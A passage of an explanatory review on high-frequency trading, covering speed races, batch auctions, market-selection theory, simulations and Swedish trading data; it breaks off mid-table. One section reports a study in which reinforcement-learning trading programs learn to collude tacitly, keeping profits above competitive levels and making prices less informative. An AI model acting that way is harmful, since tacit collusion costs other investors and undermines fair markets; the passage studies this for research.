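The model also covers firms with unequal chances of winning a race. At a half-spread of 1 cent, a firm that wins a fraction *w* of all races earns 90*w* cents a day as a sniper. As the market maker, it collects 90 cents a day from investors and loses a fraction 1 − *w* of the prize, which also leaves 90*w* cents.

The following table applies this rule to a leader with identical fast rivals, which enter until they break even. The last column converts the Herfindahl index of revenue into the number of equal-revenue firms that would give the same index.

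| Leader's chance of winning a race | Leader's revenue (cents a day) | Leader's profit | Other fast firms | Equivalent equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 45 | 36 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 100% | 90 | 81 | 0 | 1 |

If one firm is always first, the others earn nothing from racing. They can't snipe its quotes because it always cancels in time, and it reaches everyone else's stale quotes before they do, so they have no reason to pay for speed.

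*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) shows that slow firms don't have to leave the market, because they can still make markets at the same spread. A slow firm loses every race, which costs it 90 cents a day, but it earns 90 cents from investors and spends nothing on speed, so it breaks even. The leader takes the whole prize by sniping the slow firm, and could earn the same by quoting at 1 cent itself. Investors gain nothing when the race disappears, because they still pay 90 cents, of which 81 is now the leader's profit.

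Such a lead is hard to sustain, because a rival would pay almost 90 cents a day to take it over. If anyone can buy more speed, the leader has to keep outspending its rivals and may still end up spending its profit on equipment. To keep making a profit, a firm needs an advantage that rivals can't buy for less than it earns, perhaps a better engineering team or a signal nobody else has noticed. The model doesn't explain where such an advantage comes from. Budish and colleagues argue that some firm will always be faster than the rest, however fast the market becomes, but it need not always be the same firm.

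Races are also less predictable than in the bottom row of the table. Small random delays in an exchange's computers sometimes put the slower message first, which Aquilina and colleagues observed in about 4 percent of races in London. A firm with a very narrow lead may therefore win most races but not all.

### Positional competition and wasted investment

When a firm becomes faster, every rival becomes slower relative to it, even though their equipment works as well as before. Baron and colleagues call this a positional externality, a term they take from the economist Robert Frank. An externality is a cost of a decision that falls on others rather than on the party making it.

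Suppose the ten equal firms in the example can buy an upgrade for another 6 cents a day. The first firm to buy it wins every race, and its revenue jumps from 9 cents to 90. The others have to follow or lose their racing revenue. Once all ten have upgraded, each wins one race in ten again but now pays 15 cents a day for speed. The 90-cent prize can support only six such firms, so four leave. Investors still pay a half-spread of 1 cent, and the six remaining firms spend as much on speed as the ten did before. All ten firms were equally good, and the four that left may have had less money in reserve or worse luck. An outsider who saw the industry become faster and more concentrated might still conclude that competition had rewarded the better firms.

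Fixed costs can also favor firms that trade many stocks. Suppose the same equipment works in ten such stocks. Firms that trade all ten will keep entering until each earns only 0.9 cents a day per stock, or 9 cents in total, which just covers its costs. A firm that trades only one stock then can't pay for its equipment, however good it is at trading that stock.

The most familiar real case is the Spread Networks cable from Chicago to New Jersey, which cost about $300 million, according to *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. If the cable only determined who reached a stale price first, society got very little for the money.

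Economists who model speed disagree mainly about whether it has uses beyond giving fast traders an advantage over slow ones. In Biais, Foucault and Moinas's *Equilibrium Fast Trading* (2015), fast connections help institutions find attractive prices among many competing exchanges and so complete trades they would otherwise miss. But the fast institutions also see market information before the slow ones, who then trade at a disadvantage. Each institution considers only its own gain, not this harm, when deciding whether to invest in speed, so together they invest too much.

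Their model also differs from the Budish model in how firms respond to each other. In the example above, every entrant reduces the reward for the next one, and entry stops at ten. Biais, Foucault and Moinas (2013), in a draft of the same paper, show that one firm's investment in speed can also increase the incentive for others to invest, producing investment waves in which institutions buy speed just to keep up. This can happen because, according to *Equilibrium High Frequency Trading*, a set of slides on their model, a new fast trader harms everyone but can harm slow traders most. When it does, the advantage of being fast grows with the number of fast traders. Under some conditions, a market with no fast traders and a market with only fast traders are both stable, while any mixed market moves toward one or the other. Slow traders may therefore disappear from one market and survive in a similar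 one because the two started with different shares of fast traders.

The best remedy in the paper is a tax on investment in speed, equal to the harm that investment does to others, with fast and slow traders in the same market. A complete ban on fast trading would be worse than having two types of market, one that admits fast traders and one that excludes them. In the ten-firm example, a tax of 9 cents a day on each fast firm would double the cost of speed and reduce the number of firms to five. Total spending on equipment would fall from 90 cents a day to 45, and the government would collect the other 45. Investors would pay the same half-spread as before, because the cost of speed affects only how many firms share the prize.

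Firms could also invest too little. *Trading Speed Competition*, a paper reposted by Hedge Fund Alpha, models traders who post offers and traders who look for them. Each side's speed helps the other, because an offer is more useful if someone notices it quickly, and monitoring the market is more useful if offers reappear quickly. Neither side takes the other's benefit into account, so both tend to spend too little. This result depends on each extra bit of speed adding the same amount to the gains from trade. If the added gains shrink as trading gets faster, an arms race becomes much more likely. Shrinking gains seem plausible at HFT speeds, because an investor may care whether a trade takes a minute or a second, but hardly whether it takes 50 microseconds or 40.

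### Slower firms that survive by specializing

In all these race models, a slow firm at best breaks even unless it has something to offer that speed doesn't provide.

Slower firms may be able to compete through their capacity to hold risk. The economist Brian Weller models market making as a chain in which the fastest firms trade with investors first, then pass the shares on to slower firms that can hold them for longer. Suppose a fast firm buys a share from an investor for 1 cent less than it is worth and sells it seconds later to a slower firm for 0.4 cents less than it is worth. The fast firm earns 0.6 cents for being first. The slower firm expects to earn 0.4 cents for bearing the risk that the price falls before it can sell. It doesn't need to be the fastest, but it needs enough capital to survive the losses when the price does fall.

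Ioanid Roşu's model produces a similar division of labor from different assumptions. All traders receive information about a stock's value, but some process it sooner, and these fast traders make most of the profits. A fast trader that strongly dislikes holding shares buys on good news and soon sells part of what it bought to slower traders, who are by then buying on the same news. The fast trader avoids long-term bets, and the slower traders still profit from the part of the news that the price doesn't yet reflect.

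A slower trader may also have a different reason to trade. *Who Provides Liquidity, and When* (Li, Wang and Ye, 2019) models the programs that pension funds and other large investors use to buy or sell at low cost. These programs compete with HFT firms to post resting orders. A market maker posts an order only if it expects to profit from it. A fund that has to buy anyway will post one if that costs less than paying the spread, so it can offer a better price than any market maker would. If prices can vary continuously, these slower programs supply most of the resting orders. Real exchanges allow only fixed price steps, usually one cent in the US, which can stop a fund from outbidding a market maker by a small amount. If both then post the same price, the faster firm gets ahead in the queue and trades first.

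Trading venues can divide the market in a similar way. In Pagnotta and Philippon's *Competing on Speed* (2016), faster venues charge higher fees and attract the investors who value speed most, which leaves room for slower, cheaper venues.

In these models, competition could favor traits other than speed. If profit depended only on a firm's rank in speed, competition would favor only the traits that make a firm first. If firms can specialize, one may last because it is fast and another because it has patient owners or a lot of capital. The two kinds might depend on each other, since the fast firms Weller describes need someone to sell to. Distinguishing specialization from a race with one winner would require evidence that slower firms earn steadily from a different kind of trade, rather than just failing more slowly.

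### Frequent batch auctions and the replies to them

Budish and colleagues attribute the race for speed to the design of exchanges, so they propose that exchanges use frequent batch auctions. In these auctions, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at once at a single price.

This weakens the race in two ways. First, a small lead in speed seldom matters. A sniper that is 10 microseconds faster than the market maker can exploit its lead only if news arrives so late in the interval that the sniper can respond before the auction and the market maker can't. With an interval of a tenth of a second, this happens for about one piece of news in 10,000. Second, if the market maker does fail to cancel, several snipers will usually have time to send orders for the same stale quote. The auction doesn't favor the earliest order, so they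 have to outbid each other, and the price rises toward the new value. Being slightly faster therefore earns almost nothing, and in the worked example the half-spread falls to zero because the market maker has no other costs to cover.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) sent an early draft of their paper to the US futures regulator with a letter recommending a switch from continuous trading to batch auctions. They argued that batch auctions would also make markets deeper, with more shares available near the current price, which would reduce their vulnerability to small flash crashes. In the race model, continuous trading discourages depth because a market maker that offers a second share at the same price can lose both to a sniper, while most investors in the example want only one.

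Haas and Zoican reply in *Discrete or continuous trading* that batch auctions do not necessarily make trading cheaper. In their model, an HFT firm may submit a quote and not finish processing the latest news before the auction. A firm that has already processed the news can then trade against that quote. HFT firms also quote more than investors need, which leaves more for the informed firm to trade against. As a result, arbitrage profits and the spread can be larger than in a continuous market. The disagreement depends on whether several firms usually understand the news before the auction and bid away the profit, as Budish and colleagues expect, or only one does and faces no competing bids. A longer interval between auctions should help by giving more firms time to process the news, but it also makes investors wait.

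*High-Frequency Trading and Market Performance* relaxes another simplification in the worked example, that news arrives for free. Its model includes investors who pay for research and trade on what they find across several exchanges with random delays. HFT firms that detect the first part of such an investor's order can trade ahead of the rest, which reduces the reward for research. A trading design that prevents this may therefore make prices more informative as well as reducing waste.

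Ending latency arbitrage would save investors much less than the whole spread. Aquilina and colleagues estimated, from London data for 2015, that races cost other traders about 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value traded. The average spread they paid was a little over 3 basis points, so trading would become about 17 percent cheaper. The rest of the spread covers costs that the simple race model leaves out, such as trading with better-informed investors.

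Exchanges have little reason to make the change themselves, because they sell the colocation space and fast data feeds that firms need for the race. Budish has made this conflict of interest part of his case in later work, including a talk summarized by a16z crypto, the digital-currency arm of a venture capital firm. Some exchanges have proposed a milder remedy called a speed bump, a short delay on certain orders that gives market makers time to cancel their quotes. Aquilina and colleagues list five such proposals made between 2015 and 2019 and find no broad consensus among regulators on whether to intervene.

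## Models and simulations of which traders survive

Economists who study market selection start with firms or traders that differ, unlike the identical firms in the race model. They let them reinvest their earnings and work out who ends up with the money. These economists mostly had ordinary companies and investors in mind, but their models lead to predictions about risk, payouts and forecasting that trading records can test.

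### Surviving without maximizing profit

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that a firm survives if it makes a profit, whatever its reasoning was. It only needs to do better than its actual rivals, not earn the highest possible profit. In his example, thousands of travelers leave Chicago on roads they choose at random, and only one road has gasoline stations. Soon only the travelers on that road are still moving. An observer might credit them with foresight, though they were just lucky. If the stations move to another road, a different group will keep moving, although nobody has changed course.

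Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that firms that behave as if they were maximizing profit gain the resources to expand, while other firms lose resources. Economists can therefore assume that firms maximize profit, even if no manager does the calculation. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews how well this argument holds. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter found that profit maximizers take over the market if firms grow by reinvesting, prices are fixed and every firm has access to the same technology. But firms' growth usually changes market prices, and this can change which firm is most profitable. Blume and Easley showed in 2002 that the process may then never settle down, and that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

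Alchian also warned against treating a firm's long survival as evidence of skill. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm's age is therefore little evidence of skill unless one knows how many firms started, how large their bets were and how often they made them. Luck is a poor explanation for HFT firms' steady daily profits, but Alchian's warning applies fully to decisions such as whether to lease a new cable or enter a new market, because a firm makes them only a few times in its life.

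### How much to bet

A firm with a profitable strategy can still ruin itself by betting too much on it. For example, suppose a bettor starts with $100 and repeatedly makes an even-money bet that wins 60 percent of the time, staking the same fraction of current wealth in every round. In the table, "typical" is the result with exactly 60 wins in 100 rounds, and "average" is the mean over all possible sequences of wins and losses.

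| Stake | Average gain per round | Typical growth per round | Typical wealth after 100 rounds | Average wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% | $450 | $724 |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% | $749 | $5,050 |
| 50% | 10% | −3.3% | $3.34 | $1.38 million |

A bettor who starts with $100 and stakes half their money each round has $150 after winning the first round, then $75 after losing the second. With a stake of 20 percent, the same two rounds leave $96. Large stakes raise the average because a few lucky bettors become extremely rich, but about three in four bettors who stake half end up with less than they started with.

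For an even-money bet with a 60 percent chance of winning, typical wealth grows fastest at a stake of 20 percent, which is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. This is the Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956. Staking half the Kelly amount still gives three-quarters of the growth, whereas any stake above about 39 percent, nearly double the Kelly amount, makes typical wealth shrink.

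A bettor who follows the Kelly rule and believes the chance of winning an even-money bet is 75 percent stakes 50 percent of their capital each time. If the true chance is 60 percent, the bet is still favorable, but repeatedly staking that much eventually loses nearly everything. The best of many backtests tends to overstate a strategy's edge, so a trading firm has good reason to stake less than the Kelly rule implies based on its own estimates.

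Over short periods, though, recklessness can look like skill. Suppose 1,000 bettors stake 20 percent of their money each round and another 1,000 stake 50 percent. After 100 rounds, the luckiest bettor in each group will have won about 75 times. The one staking 20 percent will have about $328,000 and the one staking 50 percent about $48 million, so anyone who studied only the richest bettors would conclude that large stakes work. By round 1,000, the richest bettor would very probably be one who staked 20 percent.

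The example also shows why a risk limit should shrink when a firm loses money. A limit of $20 is 20 percent of $100 but 50 percent of $40. For small stakes, typical growth roughly equals the average return minus half the variance of returns. If two firms reinvest their profits and have the same average return, the one with steadier returns will usually become richer.

### Paying out profits

Many HFT firms may have little use for reinvested profit. In the race model, a firm with twice the capital does not compete for a larger prize, so its owners might as well withdraw the profit. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, show that withdrawing profit can eventually cause a firm to fail.

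In one model, a firm's earnings vary at random, and it fails when its capital runs out. Each extra dollar of capital adds less to earnings than the one before. Owners who want to maximize the present value of their dividends therefore let capital build up to a certain level and withdraw everything above it. Because capital never exceeds that level, and each time it reaches that level there is some chance that a run of losses will bankrupt the firm, the firm is certain to fail given unlimited time.

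Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million, and can't raise new money. If it starts with $40 million and its owners withdraw everything above that amount, it will last about nine years on average. If it starts with $80 million and they withdraw only what exceeds that, it will last about 99 years on average. If it starts with $40 million and they instead take a fixed $5 million a year, it has a 63 percent chance of never failing.

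Owners who accept lower dividends can still find investors if they offer the return the market requires. Dutta and Radner conclude that, after a long time, practically all surviving firms will be ones that did not maximize profit. This weakens Friedman's argument less than it seems to, because a patient owner may put off failure for a century, and a real firm might raise new capital after a bad year. Still, the result suggests that firms with similar trading results can have very different chances of survival if their owners leave different amounts of money in the business.

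### When accurate traders win

The odds in the betting example never change, but market prices depend on what other traders believe and how much money they have. Blume and Easley (2008) work through a simple market of this kind in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*. In each round, one of two events, A or B, happens, and traders buy claims that pay $1 if the event they chose occurs. Each trader divides its money between the two claims in proportion to the probabilities it assigns to the events. The price of each claim is then the average probability traders assign to that event, weighted by their wealth.

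Suppose A happens 60 percent of the time and B happens otherwise. Two equally rich traders each divide all their money between claims on A and B in proportion to their beliefs. One correctly puts the chance of A at 60 percent and the other puts it at 75 percent, so a claim that pays $1 if A happens costs 67.5 cents. If A happens, the accurate trader's $100 becomes $88.89 and the other's becomes $111.11. If B happens, the accurate trader has $123.08 and the other has $76.92. The accurate trader falls behind in 60 percent of rounds but gains more in the rest, and after 100 rounds in which A happens 60 times, it is 224 times as rich as the other. By then the price of a claim on A has moved almost to 60 cents. Neither trader changed its beliefs, so the market became accurate entirely through selection.

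If no trader has accurate beliefs, the one closest to the truth eventually takes all the money, and the price settles at that trader's mistaken estimate. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler distance, the average logarithm of the true probability of what happens divided by the probability the trader gave it. Selection can also make prices less accurate. If one trader believes A's chance is 50 percent and an equally rich one believes it is 70 percent, their errors cancel and the price is correct at 60 cents. But 50 percent is slightly closer to the truth by this measure, so that trader gradually takes all the money and the price falls to 50 cents. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* identifies this loss of balancing errors as a general feature of the standard selection models.

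Survival also depends on how much a trader saves. In Blume and Easley's model, a trader's survival index is the logarithm of its discount factor, a measure of patience, minus the Kullback–Leibler distance of its beliefs from the true probabilities. In the example, the discount factor equals the share of wealth a trader keeps invested each round. If the accurate trader spends 7 percent of its wealth each round and the mistaken one spends only 1 percent, the mistaken one eventually holds almost all the wealth. Large payouts can therefore outweigh better forecasting, even without the bankruptcies in Dutta and Radner's model.

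Blume and Easley (1992) compared rules for saving and betting, and found that the winner was a trader who bet in proportion to the true probabilities and saved at least as much as anyone else. Rational traders whose attitudes to risk led them to bet differently could lose everything to traders whose rules made no sense. *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) and Blume and Easley (2006) then studied traders who plan both their saving and their bets over an unlimited future. In these models, attitudes to risk do not affect who survives, because traders adjust their saving as well. Among equally patient traders, only those with accurate beliefs survive, provided at least one exists. This result requires that total wealth in the economy stays within limits and that markets are complete, meaning that traders can bet on every possible outcome.

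A trader with accurate beliefs can lose out to one with inaccurate beliefs when markets are incomplete, meaning that traders cannot bet on every outcome. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, an asset doubles the buyer's money each round. One trader knows this, while another always expects the asset to triple it. The optimist saves more in order to buy more of the asset, and no contract lets the accurate trader bet against that belief. If the two start with equal wealth, the accurate trader holds less than 2 percent of their combined wealth ten rounds later. HFT firms can usually bet against a mistaken price, but they cannot buy a contract on whether a rival's new cable will pay off, so optimism about such projects may survive longer than poor price forecasts.

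The theory also gives some support to simple forecasting models. If several traders all learn the truth eventually, those who have to estimate more quantities from the same data learn it more slowly, and in complete markets this alone is enough to drive them out. A simpler model has this advantage only if it can represent the truth.

Traders usually have to pay for information, which complicates the argument that accuracy helps them survive. *Market Selection and Asymmetric Information* (Mailath and Sandroni, 2000) shows that how traders gather information affects their chances of survival. According to Blume and Easley, later research found that uninformed traders do not disappear when informed traders have to pay for information. Slow market makers can similarly survive in the race model.

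### Mistaken traders who survive

*The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) is the best-known case against the idea that markets eliminate mistaken traders. In the model, noise traders misjudge how variable returns are, so they take more risk than they intend and can earn higher average returns than rational investors. They can eventually hold most of the wealth, even though they also consume more.

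Blume and Easley raise two objections. First, noise traders do not affect prices in the model, but they would if they owned most of the wealth, and rational traders could then profit from their mistakes. Second, Blume and Easley dispute the claim that individual noise traders may fail while the group prospers. In the betting example, an infinitely large group of reckless bettors has an average wealth of $1.38 million after 100 rounds, because some of them are always lucky enough to keep the average high. Any real group is finite, so if the game continues long enough, even its luckiest members end up poor.

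Both objections are strong when applied to survival over an unlimited period. Over a few years, De Long and colleagues' conclusion seems more plausible, especially for a firm too small to move prices. A group of HFT firms that takes too much risk could earn the highest revenue in a five-year sample even if its strategy can't survive in the long run.

### Reliable organizations and the Red Queen

Sociologists have studied the survival of organizations rather than traders. Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984) that selection favors organizations that are reliable and accountable. An accountable organization can document how it used its resources and reconstruct the decisions behind a result. Both qualities require an organization to work in much the same way from day to day. The routines that keep its work consistent also make it slow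 to change, and a major reorganization raises its risk of failure until new routines are in place. An industry should therefore fill with reliable and accountable organizations that are hard to reform.

Hannan and Freeman assumed that selection favors reliable organizations but did not demonstrate it. The betting example gives an independent reason to expect this, since steady returns compound faster than variable ones with the same average. It is less clear that reliability makes an HFT firm slow to change. A program repeats its routine exactly, but the firm can replace it overnight. The people who test and supervise the new program still have to learn how it behaves. Accountability may also matter less to a firm that trades its owners' money and has no clients, though it still has to answer to regulators and brokers.

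According to William Barnett's Red Queen theory, competition helps make firms stronger. He named it after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. A firm that is losing to its rivals looks for improvements. If it finds some, its rivals do worse and start looking too, so all of them become more capable while their relative positions may hardly change. The falling latencies in Stockholm fit this description well.

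The lessons a firm learns from competing with one set of rivals may be of little use against another. In a 1996 study of Illinois banks, Barnett and Morten Hansen found that recent exposure to competition lowered a bank's risk of failure, while older exposure raised it. They took this as a sign that banks had adapted to conditions that no longer held. An HFT firm that has spent a decade becoming faster could similarly be badly prepared for a market in which clients choose among dealers on price and size. This is hard to test because competition also removes weak firms, so the survivors look stronger even if none has learned anything.

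### Simulated market ecology

In *Market Force, Ecology and Evolution*, Farmer (2002) compares trading strategies to species and the capital invested in them to populations. A strategy that exploits a pattern in prices weakens that pattern, but its trades may create another that a different strategy can exploit. Farmer proposes mapping which strategies profit from which others, as ecologists map food webs.

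In *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020) simulated a small market with one stock, one bond and three strategies. Value investors buy when the stock looks cheap relative to its dividends. Trend followers buy after the price has risen. Noise traders trade mostly at random but are slightly more likely to buy when the stock is cheap. Each simulation covered 200 years in daily steps, and each strategy reinvested its profits.

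No strategy was best in every market. Value investing and trend following both became less profitable as more money followed them, which traders call crowding. Near the point where value investing, trend following and noise trading all earned the same return, about 2.05 percent a year, crowding hurt trend followers roughly twenty times as much as it hurt noise traders. Each strategy there also benefited when either of the others grew. When value investors held 55 percent of the wealth, however, growth in trend following reduced their returns. A firm's success may therefore depend as much on how many rivals use its strategy as on the strategy itself.

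Selection was also very slow. From most starting points, the simulations moved on average toward equal returns. Individual simulations strayed far from this average path, and after 200 years the strategies' shares of wealth were often more than 20 percent away from it. Moving capital faster toward profitable strategies made little difference, because chance made it hard to tell which strategies were better.

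Scholl and colleagues calculate that confirming a difference in skill takes roughly (*s*/Δ*S*)² years if returns are independent and conditions stay the same, where Δ*S* is the difference in annual Sharpe ratio and *s* is the number of standard deviations required. At two standard deviations, confirming a difference of 0.1 takes 400 years, while a difference of 1 takes four. Differences of about 1 are plausible among HFT firms, so selection based on performance could work much faster there than among ordinary investment funds. But the microwave advantage of 2011 and 2012 lasted two years at most, and an investor could have confirmed a strategy's superiority in that time only if its Sharpe ratio was at least 1.4 higher.

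Selection in this market did not reward strategies for keeping prices stable. Volatility rose with the wealth of trend followers and fell with the wealth of value investors, and in one 200-year run the three strategies' wealth accounted for 79 percent of the variation in volatility. The most volatile periods came when value investors suddenly lost money while trend followers were still rich. Because the simulation has three fixed strategies and no new entrants, it is a much better guide to how capital moves between strategies than to which firms would survive.

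### Algorithms that learn to trade less

Unlike the traders in Scholl and colleagues' simulation, whose strategies never change, the simulated traders in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji 2025) learn. Each has private information about an asset's value, and its trades reveal some of that information by moving the price. The traders use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program estimates how much each action will earn and updates the estimate after every trial. They play the same trading game repeatedly until their behavior settles down (Yang 2025, a discussion of the paper with the same title).

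In an invented example, two traders know that a share is worth 12 cents more than its current price. Every 100 shares that either of them buys raises the price for both by 1 cent.

| First trader buys | Second trader buys | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | $16 | $16 |
| 300 | 300 | $18 | $18 |
| 450 | 300 | $20.25 | $13.50 |
| 500 | 400 | $15 | $12 |

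When both buy 400 shares, neither can gain by changing its order alone, so this is the competitive outcome. Both would earn more by buying 300, but each could then earn still more by buying 450 while the other stayed at 300. Dou and colleagues found that their programs learned to keep profits above the competitive level without any agreement, means of communication or intent to collude. As a result, prices reflected the traders' information less well.

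The programs came to trade cautiously in two ways. One was a price-trigger strategy, in which a trader trades cautiously until an unusual price suggests that a rival has traded aggressively, and then does the same. The threat of lower profits later discourages rivals from seeking more profit now. The other was a flaw in learning, which Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023) called collusion through biased learning. If an aggressive trade loses money through bad luck, the program lowers its estimate of aggressive trading and seldom tries it again, so it rarely corrects the mistake. It does correct overestimates, because it keeps choosing the overestimated action and observing the results. Programs with the same bias can therefore all become cautious without threatening one another.

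Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion without agreement or intent is a contradiction in terms. The objection is serious for antitrust law, but it does not change the traders' profits in the simulation. A better reason for caution is that none of the firms in AFM's 2022 survey used reinforcement learning to trade. The Wharton paper was also still under revision for the *American Economic Review* in July 2025, according to Dou's publication page.

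The simulated traders adapt but never go bankrupt, so the result does not show that selection favors restraint, and it could favor the opposite. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that a firm with market power can outlast profit-maximizing firms by hurting them more than it hurts itself. In the last row of the table, the first trader gives up $1 compared with the competitive outcome but costs its rival $4. If survival depends on having more money than one's rivals, buying 500 shares is the better policy. For the same reason, HFT firms might keep buying speed past the point where it pays for itself.

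### Predicted traits

These theories suggest six traits to look for in the data. The last column gives the result that would support each prediction. No difference, or the opposite result, would count against the prediction.

| Predicted trait | Basis | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Modest stakes that shrink after losses | Kelly rule | Of firms with similar average revenue, those with steadier revenue last longer |
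| Profits kept in the firm | Dutta and Radner | Firms that pay out less of their profit fail less often |
| Accurate forecasts | Blume and Easley | Firms that predict prices better gain market share, after allowing for payouts |
| Reliable routines | Hannan and Freeman | Firms with fewer operating errors last longer, and failures rise after reorganizations |
| Recent experience of strong rivals | Barnett | Such firms survive more often in the same market but not in unfamiliar ones |
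| A strategy few rivals use | Scholl and colleagues | A strategy's returns fall as more capital follows it, and firms with unusual strategies keep theirs for longer |

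## Trading records: who earns the revenue, who wins races and who leaves

Ordinary market data show what traded and at what price, but not who traded. To find out which firms earn the revenue and which leave, researchers need records that identify each trader, and regulators usually keep these confidential. Three studies based on such records cover Swedish shares from 2010 to 2014, US stock index futures from 2010 to 2012, and London shares in the autumn of 2015.

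### Revenue in Swedish shares

Baron and colleagues used the reports that financial firms must file with the Swedish regulator after each trade. These reports cover all trading venues and name both sides of the trade, as well as any client a broker was acting for. The 2017 working paper contains the full results, and the abstract of the 2019 journal version has the same conclusions about speed.

The researchers calculated each firm's trading revenue for each stock and day. They assumed the firm began the day with no shares, and valued whatever it still held at the end of the day at the closing price. For example, a firm might buy 1,000 shares at 100 kronor, sell 900 of them at 100.05, and keep 100 shares that close at 99.90. It paid 100,000 kronor and ended up with 100,035 in sale proceeds and shares, so its revenue is 35 kronor.

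The table shows how widely the 16 firms differed. Each column ranks the firms separately, so the median firm by revenue may not be the median firm by volume.

| Position among the firms | Daily revenue (kronor) | Annual Sharpe ratio | Daily trading volume (million kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | −7,572 | −1.47 | 4 |
| 25th percentile | −487 | 0.33 | 7 |
| Median | 6,990 | 1.61 | 64 |
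| 75th percentile | 31,968 | 7.02 | 508 |
| 90th percentile | 61,354 | 11.14 | 909 |

At the exchange rate of late 2014, the median firm earned about $900 a day and the firm at the 90th percentile about $7,900. The Sharpe ratios differ just as much. Under the usual statistical assumptions, a firm with a ratio of 1.61 makes money on 54 percent of days, and one with a ratio of 11.1 on about 76 percent. The same firms remain far ahead when the highest exchange fees they could have paid are deducted, so fees do not explain the gap.

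About a quarter of the firms lost money on average, even before paying for staff and equipment. They may not have been failing, because the records leave out futures and options. A firm that sells an index future and buys the underlying shares will seem to lose money whenever the shares fall, even if it gains as much on the future. Baron and colleagues dropped trades marked as related to derivatives, but this probably removes only part of the problem. The median firm ended the day with a position equal to 13 percent of its trading volume, and the firm at the 90th percentile with 63 percent, which suggests that some of the firms were doing something other than quick trading in shares.

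All the HFT firms together also earned little, about 257,000 kronor a day in these 25 stocks, or roughly $8 million a year. Swedish shares were a minor market for an international trading firm, which could abandon them at little cost.

### Rank in speed

The researchers measured latency by timing how quickly a firm traded after somebody traded against one of its resting orders. If the firm traded aggressively in the same stock and on the same venue within a second, they counted the time between the two trades as a reaction time. A firm's latency for the month was the cutoff for its fastest 0.1 percent of reactions, which is about the tenth fastest for a firm with 10,000 reactions.

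They then compared firms within the same month, allowing for differences in how long each firm held shares, how large its positions were and how aggressively it traded. The first two columns of figures come from their estimates, and the last is the ratio of the two.

| Speed rank that month | Daily revenue (kronor) | Daily volume (million kronor) | Revenue per million kronor traded |
|---|---|---|---|
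| Fastest | 50,984 | 680 | 75 |
| Second to fifth | 26,345 | 399 | 66 |
| Sixth or lower | 10,894 | 198 | 55 |

The fastest firm earned nearly five times as much as firms outside the top five. After accounting for a firm's speed rank, its latency in microseconds made no detectable difference to what it earned, as the race model predicts.

The size of the leader's advantage is much less certain. The fastest firm earned an estimated 24,639 kronor a day more than the other four in the top five, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 600 to 48,600. The result also depends on the measure of speed. When firms are ranked by how often they were first in the queue at a newly opened price level, the leader earned about 6.5 times as much as firms outside the top five. When they are ranked by the average of all their reactions shorter than a millisecond, the ratio is about 3.7, and the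 leader's earnings are no longer reliably distinguishable from those of the other four. This may mean that a firm's fastest reactions matter more than its usual ones.

The leader earned more mostly because it traded more. Its volume was 3.4 times that of the slower firms, while its revenue per krona traded was only about a third higher. Baron and colleagues also estimated the effect of speed on revenue per krona directly and found no stable relationship. They concluded that the fastest firms capture more opportunities but are no better at judging each one.

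That conclusion may be too strong, because the same study found that fast firms chose better moments to trade. In the ten seconds after a top-five firm traded aggressively, the price moved about 16 percent further in its favor than after a slower firm's trade. The top five also earned about half a basis point more on their resting orders over ten seconds. Daily revenue per krona includes price changes on shares that a firm holds for hours, which could easily hide an advantage this small. A top firm's software is probably both quicker and slightly more selective, but the extra volume matters more for revenue.

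Firms that held smaller positions relative to their volume also earned more. This is weak support for the prediction that modest stakes help a firm succeed, because a firm that wins many small trades will have a low ratio of positions to volume however cautious or reckless its managers are.

### How long a lead lasts

Selection requires lasting differences between firms. Baron and colleagues tested whether differences in revenue last by comparing each firm's revenue, relative to the other firms, with its relative revenue in the previous month. The coefficient was 0.631, so a firm one standard deviation above the average in one month would be expected to be 0.631 standard deviations above it in the next. Mutual funds, by comparison, generally show little persistence.

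A month-to-month coefficient of 0.631 is weak evidence about longer periods. If a lead shrinks to 63 percent of its size every month, less than half a percent of it remains after a year. But if some firms are permanently better and monthly luck only obscures the difference, the coefficient from one January to the next would also be about 0.631.

The daily results help to choose between these explanations. The day-to-day coefficient for revenue was 0.235. If real advantages faded that quickly, almost nothing would remain after a week, and the monthly coefficient would be about 0.01. If advantages were permanent and only daily luck obscured them, averaging over a month would cancel most of the luck, and the monthly coefficient would be about 0.87. The estimated monthly coefficient lies between the two, so a lead typically lasts for months but probably not indefinitely. With so few firms, though,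 the true coefficient could plausibly be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.85, so leads could still be nearly permanent.

The test also excludes the firms for which persistence matters most, those that have a terrible month and then leave, because they have no revenue in the following month to compare.

### Concentration and daily luck

Baron and colleagues calculated Herfindahl indices for each trading day and averaged them over half-years. The table shows the averages for the second half of each year, with the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index in brackets. The number of active firms is an estimate, calculated by dividing the industry's total revenue by the average revenue per firm.

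| Second half of | Active firms | Index by revenue | Index by volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 8 | 0.354 (2.8) | 0.304 (3.3) |
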